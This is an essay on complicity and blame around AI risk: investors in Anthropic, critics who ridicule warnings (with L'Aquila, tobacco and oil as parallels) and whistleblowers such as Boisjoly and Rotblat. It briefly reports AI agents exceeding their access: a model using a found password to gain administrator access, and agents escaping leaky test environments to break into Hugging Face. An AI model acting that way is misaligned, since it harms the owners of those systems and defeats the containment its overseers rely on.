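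Withholding new money is more powerful than selling existing shares. In 1985 Chase Manhattan, an American bank, declined to renew its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, and within weeks the government had to suspend repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. Investors could similarly have more influence over an AI company that needs enormous sums for computing by declining to buy new shares than by selling existing ones on the stock exchange.

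Owners who keep their shares can try to change the company from within. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the oil company's board. That would be very difficult at Anthropic. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public shareholders couldn't outvote them even if they all agreed, and a trust chooses the majority of the directors. Hoping to change the company from within is therefore a weak reason for a member of the public to hold Anthropic shares.

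The remaining reason to sell is to keep one's hands clean. Bernard Williams treated this wish sympathetically in 1973, in his story of George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a keener man will take the job and work faster. Williams thought George could be right to refuse anyway, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Whether this reasoning supports selling shares depends on what makes owning them wrong. Under Lepora and Goodin's account, someone whose shares could make no causal difference isn't complicit, so they may have no wrongdoing to end by selling. Lawson (2013) extends Kutz's principle, arguing that people who knowingly participate in a collective harm are to blame even if they contribute nothing causally. On that view, selling ends the participation but doesn't cancel blame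 for the years before.

Lawson's view seems too strict for a saver whose fund holds a thousand companies. But even someone who didn't help commit a wrong may have a duty to give up any profit they made from it, and selling the investment at a high price doesn't fulfill that duty.

### Money meant to make AI safer

Some of AI's early funders resembled a George who took the job. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. It said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and try to influence the company's approach to safety and governance. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was then a researcher at OpenAI. The Amodeis now run Anthropic.

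The grant drew criticism within weeks, when the blogger Benjamin Hoffman called the board seat "surprisingly expensive." Later events partly supported him. OpenAI set up a profit-seeking arm in 2019, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. The directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days. If a majority of the board couldn't keep him out, one seat was probably worth less than Open Philanthropy had hoped. But the grant also helped a company that at the time employed several of the field's leading safety researchers, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without them.

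Open Philanthropy's contribution may also have been more important than it looked. Its $30 million grant seems minor beside the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's backers had announced. But OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received only about $135 million in donations, which would make the grant more than a fifth of the total. If OpenAI has since taken unjustified risks, there is a case that Open Philanthropy shares responsibility for them. It also has a fairly good defense, since it gave the money to a small nonprofit laboratory years before those risks arose, and did so to reduce them.

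Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long warned about extinction from AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, worth $124 million. He has said he makes such investments to displace money from people who care less about safety and to have a voice inside the companies. By 2023 he sounded doubtful. He told the news site Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that starting another AI company was also proliferation.

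Tallinn can defend his investment as displacing careless money only if the company would have raised the same amount without him. In that case his investment didn't speed anything up, and his influence was a gain. If other investors would have stayed away, he made it possible for a new competitor to join the race, and he has to argue that this competitor makes AI safer. Both defences are respectable, but he can't use them together because they rest on opposite assumptions about whether the company needed his money.

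A funder who relies on influence should be able to name something the company did differently because of it, and should decide in advance what would make them speak out or refuse to invest again. Tallinn backed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which is the kind of response Stanbury and colleagues have in mind.

### What Anthropic's new shareholders had been told

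Tallinn could question the founders before he invested. Members of the public who bought shares in November 2026 could read the registration statement Anthropic filed in October. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors.

The filing was unusually frank for Wall Street. Anthropic told buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also admitted that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic described an incident in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access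 to someone else's system.

Others found the filing too mild. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second document for the public. Companies write risk factors to warn investors that they might lose money, so a buyer could read them all as threats to the share price.

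Few individual buyers can have done that, but they didn't need to. The warning about humanity was in the headlines three weeks before the sale, and someone putting savings into a company could and should have noticed it. Large investment firms have even less excuse. The Nuremberg judges inferred that Rasche knew what the loans were for, because bankers don't make big loans without finding out. It is reasonable to infer the same about a fund that buys a billion dollars of shares.

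So the buyers could know about the danger, and anyone who bought new shares from the company could know that they were contributing. Lepora and Goodin also require that buyers knew, or could and should have known, that what they were paying for was wrong. The filing doesn't establish that. Anthropic told investors that its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and a buyer might believe that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race, though that belief needs some support beyond the company's word. A buyer who thought Anthropic was gambling with people's lives, and bought because the price would go up, doesn't have this defence.

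The small size of each buyer's share isn't much of an excuse either. Someone who invested $1,000 supplied about one 81-millionth of the money. If the whole sum raised the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, that would mean 8 million expected deaths, or roughly one for every $10,000 invested. If the money instead lowered the risk by the same amount, every $10,000 would save about one life on average. The money might also change very little, because Anthropic already had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, although it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Nobody can say with confidence which of these is closest to the truth, but a buyer who had read the warnings had good reason to ask what effect the money would have.

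## Whether critics who ridicule warnings share responsibility

The newspaper columnist in the hospital case is less closely connected to the ten deaths than a funder who gave the builder money, because the columnist supplied only words. But Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity covers anyone who voluntarily contributes and could and should have known better, and a column can contribute to a disaster if it persuades somebody to drop a precaution.

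### Four ways to dismiss a warning

Suppose four people respond to the founder's estimate of a 10% chance of disaster. A security researcher argues in a detailed article that the agent could never get the permissions it would need to do serious damage. The columnist calls worried people a cult. A health ministry adviser goes on television to tell hospitals that they have nothing to fear. A consultant paid by the company, who has seen its alarming test results, places stories saying that experts are divided.

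All four critics turn out to be wrong. Whether any of them shares the blame depends on whether their words changed what other people did, whether they had a duty to be careful about the evidence, and whether their belief was reasonable at the time.

The researcher had a duty to reason carefully and met it. If the article was reasonable given what people knew, the researcher isn't to blame, though a hospital that relied on it could fairly ask for an explanation. The adviser's duty is much heavier, because hospitals are supposed to act on what the ministry tells them and most can't check it. The consultant doesn't believe the stories, so there is no belief to judge as reasonable or unreasonable.

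The columnist is the hardest to judge. Hospital managers shouldn't rely on a newspaper column to decide whether to buy a backup network, so a columnist's duty of care is fairly weak. Mockery also works indirectly, by making a warning embarrassing to repeat. In a 2000 paper, "Jeer Pressure", the psychologists Leslie Janes and James Olson found that students who had watched a video of one person ridiculing another conformed more to other people's apparent opinions than students who had watched someone make fun of himself. Conforming in a laboratory is very different from letting a safety bill lapse, but the result suggests that ridicule can affect people who are only watching. If the legislator dropped the bill for fear of looking foolish, the columnist contributed to that decision.

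### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

Italian courts spent years on questions like these after an earthquake in L'Aquila. Small tremors had shaken the area for months beforehand, including more than a hundred in March 2009. A technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming people by predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists had good reason to reject. On 30 March the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks, and a magnitude 4.1 tremor struck that afternoon.

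Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, reconstruct what happened next from the trial documents. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, phoned a regional councillor and rudely told her that her staff must never announce that earthquakes won't happen. He then said he was sending the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila to "shut up any imbecile" and reassure people, which he called a media move.

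The experts met for an hour the next evening. They agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, added that a big earthquake would hit L'Aquila sooner or later and that the only defence was better planning and stronger buildings. The councillor thanked them for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

However, the public mostly saw an interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had recorded before the meeting. He said the scientific community was telling him there was no danger, because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. He also agreed that people could relax with a glass of Montepulciano. Most scientists reject the idea that such tremors make a large earthquake less likely.

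The earthquake came at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Two smaller shocks had come earlier that night. Many local people usually went outside after a strong tremor, as their parents had taught them. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, prosecutors argued that 29 of the dead would have gone outside if officials had not reassured them.

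In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. He faulted them for a superficial analysis of the risk, which ignored, for example, how weak many of the city's buildings were. Many scientists were appalled, and the popular story became that Italy had jailed seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake, although Billi had said explicitly that this was not their crime. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. Bertolaso was tried separately and acquitted in 2016.

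The appeal judges thought that the experts' job was to give the department scientific advice, that their advice was sound, and that it was the department's job to inform the public. *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that a prosecutor at the highest court called the experts' message "neutral" because they had said that the chance of a major earthquake had neither risen nor fallen. She argued that the message should have made De Bernardinis more cautious.

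The courts also had to decide whether a television interview can cause a death. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, explains that for each victim they asked whether the interview had been reassuring, whether it was why that person stayed indoors, and whether the person, having gone out, would still have been outside at 3:32. The prosecution had offered an anthropologist's theory about how official statements shape behaviour. The appeal judges rejected it as untested and relied on ordinary experience and testimony about each victim's habits. They upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths.

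His lawyers had argued that the victims decided freely to stay at home, which broke the causal chain. This is a poor argument, because giving someone a reason to stay indoors can be a cause of their staying, even though the choice remains theirs. But civil judges have since reached different conclusions about similar victims. One ordered the government to pay 30 plaintiffs €8 million because of what De Bernardinis said, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*. Another ruled that some of the dead were "30 percent responsible" because they had gone back to bed after two tremors, NDTV reports. In 2024 an appeal court refused compensation to the families of seven students because it found no firm evidence that the reassurance had influenced the students, and it left the families with legal costs of about €14,000 (ANSA, 2024).

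Rejecting a bad warning is different from declaring that people are safe. The experts were right that Giuliani had no good evidence of an imminent earthquake. But De Bernardinis told the public that there was no danger, which didn't follow from the lack of evidence.

The experts' acquittal doesn't quite settle whether they did anything morally wrong. According to Cartlidge, the appeals prosecutor pointed out that none of them objected when someone at the meeting asked about the energy-release idea. They knew it was wrong and could easily have said so. Imperiale and Vanclay add that two of them phoned Bertolaso that night to tell him the meeting had gone as instructed. The experts may not have known what De Bernardinis had said on camera, which would be a reasonable excuse for not correcting it. But they at least owe the families an explanation of why they said nothing at the meeting.

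### What tobacco and oil companies knew

De Bernardinis seems to have believed what he said, but this is much harder to say of the cigarette companies. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical research and reported that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. That December the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at a New York hotel and turned to a public relations firm. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying that they believed their products did not injure health.

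An executive could perhaps have believed this sincerely in 1954, when some independent scientists still had doubts, but that excuse grew weaker every year. In 1963 the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson's, told Congress under oath that they believed it wasn't. A 1969 document from the same company contains the famous line "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

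Oil companies had early warnings from their own staff too. In 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, told the company's executives that most scientists thought burning fossil fuels was the most likely way for people to change the climate. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes reported that 63% to 83% of the warming projections Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 had been accurate. Yet in 1997 Mobil, which would soon merge with Exxon, told newspaper readers that the science was too uncertain to justify a binding plan. A strategy drafted for the American Petroleum Institute in 1998 defined victory as the point when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science.

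The case against the oil companies is a little weaker, because Exxon's scientists published much of their work in journals and it was uncertain how fast the planet would warm. ExxonMobil denies misleading anybody. But a company that has good forecasts from its own scientists can't reasonably tell the public that nobody knows enough to act.

How much effect these campaigns had is hard to tell. People had other reasons to go on smoking and driving, and the companies' spending is better evidence of their intentions than of their effect. That uncertainty affects how many deaths the companies can be blamed for, but it does little to excuse them, since they were trying to stop people from acting on a danger that their own employees had described to them.

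### Whether funded doubt should be a crime

The philosopher Lawrence Torcello argued in 2014 that paying for climate misinformation can be criminally negligent. In *Is misinformation about the climate criminally negligent?*, published in The Conversation, he asks readers to imagine a different version of the L'Aquila earthquake case. The scientists do everything they can to explain the danger and recommend an expensive plan to prepare for an earthquake. People with a financial or political interest in doing nothing then fund a campaign to discredit seismology, and nobody prepares because of it. Torcello expects many of us to agree that the funders are criminally responsible for the result. He thinks funding climate denial is the same kind of act, because the funders can foresee that a confused public will be less able to protect itself.

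He doesn't want to prosecute scientists for communicating badly, since that would discourage them from talking to the public. Nor does he want to prosecute people for voicing unpopular beliefs. He reserves the charge for organised campaigns, including the people paid to take part in them.

"Negligence" is a surprisingly mild word for this, since a funder who has read the company's own forecasts and pays to discredit them is at least reckless. But negligence would be easier to prosecute, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what the funders privately believed. They would still have to prove that the campaign did harm. Torcello's imaginary version makes this easy by stipulating that nobody prepared because of the campaign. The judges in L'Aquila needed evidence about each victim, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for someone who died in a heatwave.

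Most of the replies concern free speech. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe told Salon (2018) that he would oppose even financial liability for spreading incorrect information about climate change, "tempting though the idea is". The American Conservative accepts that regulators may punish a company for a false claim about its own conduct, such as denying that it tracks its customers' data, but objects to punishing an industry for its position on controversial science.

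In his defence of free speech, John Stuart Mill argued that even false opinions help people find the truth. Trygve Lavik, a Norwegian philosopher who wants to make climate denialism illegal, replies that Mill was defending sincere opinions, and that funded denial aims to produce doubt rather than truth (summarised in BioEdge's *Is climate change denial a crime*). *Climate Change and the Free Marketplace of Ideas* (Hodgetts and McGravey, 2020) similarly finds American law too permissive towards "professional" denial.

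Lavik's distinction works well for moral blame but would make a dangerous law, because officials would have to search people's files to find out who was sincere, and a government could use such a search to harass its critics. Officials could also use the law against people who give warnings. At the meeting in L'Aquila, an official mentioned that a special branch of the police had identified the people who were spreading alarm. After the earthquake a week later, the most anyone could easily have shown against them was that their seismology was bad, but nobody knew that when the police identified them. Kessler reached her ruling under existing laws against fraud and racketeering, so courts can already deal with some of the worst campaigns without a new crime of denial.

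### Whether extinction talk is marketing

The best-known critics of AI warnings mix argument with ridicule. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research that underlies modern AI and now runs the company AMI Labs. In the interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called Dario Amodei "deluded" and "crazy" and said that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push.

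LeCun also gave reasons. He said he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, because they were "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked, and the isolated environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He has argued for years that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate people.

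In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else by drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and cultivating the myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists, he says, then assume that the people who build the technology must know best. He describes a television presenter who could only say "Wow. Oh my god." when the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told her that a risk of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable". Ball writes that the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves, and he doesn't accuse them of knowingly lying.

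Richard Seymour comes closer to calling the warnings advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he borrows Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A machine that could destroy the world sounds worth enormous investment. Seymour also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so nothing in it could turn against us. Yet he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say.

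The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in more money whenever somebody predicts the end of the world. He mainly objects that nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligent machine would go from wanting power to killing everyone. He takes other dangers of AI seriously, and he defended Coxon against false stories about his career.

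Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote what is probably the starkest of the warnings, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they answer the charge that such warnings are marketing. They write that the behavior of smart machines doesn't depend on whether executives profit from talking about danger. They point out that researchers with nothing to sell gave these warnings years before the companies existed. They say they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk, before the two helped found OpenAI, that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

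Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a salesman's motives can't show that the product is safe. That doesn't answer Ball's complaint, though, because he is asking why anyone should take the builders' word about the danger. If somebody believes in the danger only because people at Anthropic do, it matters a great deal whether those people are good at forecasting or have something to gain. But Ball wants to challenge the industry's framing of the subject more than its probabilities, and studying that framing won't help a hospital find out whether an agent can get into its network.

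It is also unclear whether predicting extinction sells anything. LeCun agrees with Seymour about the danger but calls such predictions "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Anthropic raised a record sum two months after its researchers' remarks, which fits Seymour's view, but investors may have bought the shares despite the warnings. If fear were good advertising, more of the industry would probably use it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, has instead compared the technology to a microwave oven.

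Seymour's point about goals is less reassuring than he suggests, because Hugging Face needed protection from OpenAI's agents in July whether or not the agents had goals in his sense.

### Judging the critics before the outcome

Ball, Seymour and Marcus mostly give reasons for their disagreement. They hold no office that makes people rely on them for safety advice, and they make their arguments in public, where anyone can challenge them. Even if they are mistaken, it would be hard to blame them much.

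LeCun's case is less simple, because his reputation lets him reassure people as well as amuse them. His account of the July break-in seems largely right, and it is a good reason to blame OpenAI. But even if the break-in was "totally preventable", that doesn't justify "zero concerns". Nobody prevented it, and Hugging Face could not have fixed OpenAI's test environment. De Bernardinis made a similar leap when he turned the experts' doubts about an imminent earthquake into a claim that there was no danger.

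Two differences count in LeCun's favour. He doesn't speak for a public body, and people can easily hear the other side. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, both often warn that AI is very dangerous. In L'Aquila, a national official told residents what the scientific community thought, and few of them could have known that he was wrong. An official who announced that AI agents pose no threat to hospitals would therefore take on far more responsibility than LeCun does by saying the same thing. There is also no good reason to compare LeCun to the tobacco executives, because although he has a company to promote, he held these opinions long before he founded it.

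That comparison is fair only if a critic says one thing in private and is paid to say another. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* gives a milder example, involving a builder. When Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation but left out the threat to humanity's existence that he had written about in 2015. He may have changed his mind. If he hadn't, he gave legislators a more comfortable picture than the one he believed, though they were relying on him for an accurate one.

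### Why blaming critics can backfire

If people risk blame whenever they reject a warning that later comes true, the safe course is to endorse every warning or say nothing, and neither helps anyone work out which dangers are real. Finding a flaw in an argument that AI could cause human extinction helps its proponents, because they can repair the argument or stop worrying. Experts who advise governments are especially easy to deter. After the L'Aquila appeal, the seismologist Ian Main told Scientific American that fear of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion".

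Most warnings are also false alarms, so a critic who doubts a new one is usually right. False alarms do damage of their own. Ridicule can be useful too, because it reaches people who would never read a careful rebuttal and makes it easier to question an expert who has been treated as infallible, which could have helped Ball's stunned presenter.

These are good reasons to leave honest critics alone, but they apply less well to careless ones. If only one alarm in a hundred is justified, a columnist who laughs at all of them will be right 99 times without reading any of them, but that record doesn't show that the columnist would notice the exception. Ridicule also tends to fall on the people who look strangest rather than those with the weakest evidence. In L'Aquila, Giuliani was an easy target, and officials were so busy refuting him that the experts' meeting hardly touched on whether the city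 was prepared. Mocking a claim does less damage than mocking the people who make it, because someone with better evidence can still come forward without joining a group that everybody laughs at.

### When a careless critic turns out to be right

Suppose two columnists, without reading the engineers' reports, each mock an engineer's warning that a dam is unsafe. One dam bursts and the other stands for a century. Readers will be furious with the first columnist and forget the second. This is a case of moral luck, and on Zimmerman's view the first columnist is to blame for more things but is no more blameworthy than the second. Luck affected De Bernardinis in the same way. If no major earthquake had struck in April 2009, he would have been just as careless, but he would have had an embarrassing interview behind him and no criminal conviction.

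A critic who studied the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion can deserve less blame than one who was right without looking at it. The courts treated the L'Aquila experts roughly this way. The experts had said that a large earthquake was unlikely, and one came within a week, but unlikely events do happen, and the judges found the science behind their advice sound.

Anyone whose reassurance people may be relying on, critics included, should withdraw it as soon as there is reason to doubt it, even if it was reasonable at first. De Bernardinis was at the meeting where Barberi said a big earthquake would come sooner or later. He went straight from there to a press conference where, as Crispi notes, he didn't correct what he had said in the interview, and he then had five more days to do so.

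## What warners have discharged and what they can be blamed for

In the hospital case, the engineer who stayed and the engineer who resigned were both right about the danger, but both had helped build the agent, so they may have owed more than a warning. Warners are also accused of doing harm by warning.

### When an insider has to speak

In 2015 Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, told a state regulator that the firm was deceiving people about its product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* treats him as a standard example of a whistleblower, because he was an insider who went outside the usual chain of command to disclose non-public information about wrongdoing, with the aim of stopping it. Many business ethicists think whistleblowing needs a justification, since employees owe their firms some loyalty. Others say employees owe no loyalty,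 because they only trade labour for money.

The best-known justification comes from the philosopher Richard De George. In the passage that Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, De George permits engineers to go public about an unsafe product if they meet three conditions:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. They have got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors and have tried every other channel in the company, including the board.

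Going public becomes a duty only if they meet two more:

4. They have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

The fifth condition would excuse nearly everybody, because people can rarely show in advance that a disclosure will work. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a milder version, which requires only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice. It also lets people skip internal steps that would be too slow or too dangerous for them.

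Michael Davis argues that employees must reveal what they know if they justifiably and correctly believe that their organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak. The purpose is to end their own complicity, whether or not the disclosure stops anyone else.

Davis thinks De George's theory doesn't fit known cases of whistleblowing. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists his three complaints as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. Roughly, real whistleblowers often suffer badly for speaking up, reveal wrongs such as fraud that physically injure nobody, and fail to prevent anything. Kline replies that Davis has misread both the theory and the cases. He adds that if whistleblowing were only about escaping complicity, it would be hard to explain why governments protect whistleblowers even when a disclosure makes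 a company lose jobs and money.

The two theories give different answers about an accountant at the hospital agent's maker who comes across the bad test results by accident. De George would require the accountant to speak if the results were convincing and speaking would work. Davis probably wouldn't, because keeping the books contributes so little to the release. But Davis could require the engineer who built the agent to speak, while De George would make it optional if nobody was likely to listen. It seems reasonable to accept both duties, since people can owe others a warning because they are able to help or because they contributed to the problem.

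### The night before the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. The forecast low for the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986 was 18°F. On the coldest previous launch, hot gas had blown past the rubber seals in the booster joints when the seals were at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a conference call not to launch below 53°F.

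According to Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting*, NASA then asked him several times to quantify his concern, and he couldn't, because he lacked the additional data he had been trying to get since October. A NASA manager called the evidence inconclusive, and Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer. Boisjoly put photographs of the earlier damage in front of them and told them to look. He got cold stares, felt helpless and stopped arguing. Four executives then voted without the engineers and recommended launching when the call resumed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died.

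Under De George's theory, Boisjoly was probably not obliged to go public that night. The harm was serious and he had told his superiors, but there was no time to reach the board, and a phone call to a newspaper probably would not have stopped the countdown. It is debatable whether his evidence would have convinced an impartial observer, though it convinced his own managers until their customer objected.

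Boisjoly was in the room when an executive read NASA the managers' written case for launching, and he could have said that the engineers still disagreed, but he didn't. The case mentioned an "engineering assessment", which Boisjoly calls a lie because the engineers had made none. On Davis's view his silence matters because it let the company present its decision as partly his. He had a fairly good excuse, since NASA had just heard his objections in detail. Speaking up might not have helped either. When Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, an executive in Utah signed it instead.

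Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, tests his theory on Boisjoly's later testimony to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. De George's theory can explain the testimony because NASA meant to fly again with Thiokol's boosters, so telling the truth about the seals could still protect later crews, though it was too late to save the seven astronauts. Davis's theory can also explain it, because Boisjoly would have been complicit if he had let his employer mislead the investigators.

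In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Roger Boisjoly says that he and every other engineer who opposed the Challenger launch kept to the chain of command beforehand, and that they were punished in varying degrees for testifying afterwards. In *Closing Remarks*, he answers "an immediate yes" when asked whether he would do it again.

### Szilard's petition and Rotblat's departure

The physicist Leo Szilard thought scientists should object even when objecting was unlikely to work. In July 1945 he asked colleagues on the Manhattan Project, which was building the atomic bomb, to sign a petition to President Truman. He wrote in the cover letter that it was important to go on record "however small the chance" of influencing events (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He pointed out that many of the scientists blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against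 the Nazis, and rejected the defence that protest would have been useless. Those Germans would have risked their lives and liberty by speaking, whereas the scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge. He also thought secrecy increased the scientists' responsibility, because the public did not know there was a decision to make.

This comes close to directly denying De George's fifth condition. It is persuasive when speaking out carries little risk, though doing so may have been somewhat riskier than Szilard thought. Gene Dannen, who published Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) online, found official lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them left the project. He infers that somebody meant to retaliate.

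Seventy people signed the final version, which was milder than its reputation. They asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The army held on to the petition, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Signing the petition reduced the scientists' blame for the bombing, because it showed that they didn't share the intention and had used what influence they had. But it couldn't undo their contribution to the bomb. The petition also mentions a duty to help bring the new weapons under control, which signing alone could not fulfil.

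Joseph Rotblat, another physicist, stopped contributing altogether. He had joined the project because he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first, and he left in December 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that other scientists who shared his motive stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, thought it would save American lives, or feared for their careers. He says that most of their colleagues had no moral scruples about it.

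Rotblat left the project without warning anyone. The chief of intelligence insisted that he not discuss his reasons, so he said that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The New York Review of Books reports that security officials had threatened him with arrest, and that threat is a strong excuse for keeping quiet at the time. His departure ended his own contribution but gave his colleagues no reason to reconsider theirs, and the project continued. After the war he spent decades educating the public about nuclear weapons and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss how to reduce the danger.

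Rotblat was also slower to leave Los Alamos than the story usually suggests. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he could see as soon as he arrived, early in 1944, that his reason for being there no longer really held. He kept working for most of the year in case the Germans found a shortcut. That worry was reasonable, but a person can always find a reason of this kind to stay a little longer.

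### Staying or resigning at an AI company

AI insiders Coxon and Hubinger both warned the public, but Coxon resigned from Anthropic while Hubinger stayed. Neither course is enough by itself to discharge a warner's responsibility, because what they still owe depends on the effects of their work.

Two researchers might both say publicly that their company may cause a catastrophe, and both stay. One looks for faults in new models and can delay a release. The other makes the models more capable. The first researcher's work may reduce the danger, which is consistent with the warning. The second is still adding to the danger after announcing it, much like a drunk driver who asks someone to take his keys and then drives anyway. The second researcher could say that a replacement would be less careful, but would have to name something he or she does that a replacement wouldn't.

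Resigning ends a person's future contribution, but a model that Coxon helped to train keeps working after he leaves, and he can no longer object at meetings. Davis's theory applies only to current insiders, so it doesn't cover him once he has left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this limit implausibly excludes Jeffrey Wigand, the former tobacco executive who exposed Brown & Williamson. Someone who has left may have fewer colleagues to persuade, but they still have the knowledge they gained inside.

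De George's fourth condition is harder to meet for AI than for rockets. An employee could document that a company ran a hacking test without monitors, and an impartial observer could check it, but no document proves that a future system will kill everyone. Insiders therefore have a stronger duty to reveal particular failures than to announce a general fear of extinction, which the public has already heard. Most of the publicity has nevertheless gone to the fear of extinction.

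One way to avoid staying too long is to decide beforehand what would be a reason to leave. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that people joining a project write down why they are joining, what would definitely make them leave, and what should make them seriously consider leaving. One warning sign it lists is that an organisation starts closing off sources of criticism that could correct it.

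What people stand to lose by speaking also affects how much anyone can demand of them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. That was more than De George would have asked of him. OpenAI dropped the requirement after it became public. An employee with no savings who signed such an agreement would have a partial excuse for silence, and the company that wrote it would bear some of the blame.

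### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety committees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied mishandling anything and said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and work as they had before.

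OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust, but didn't specify what the researchers had done.

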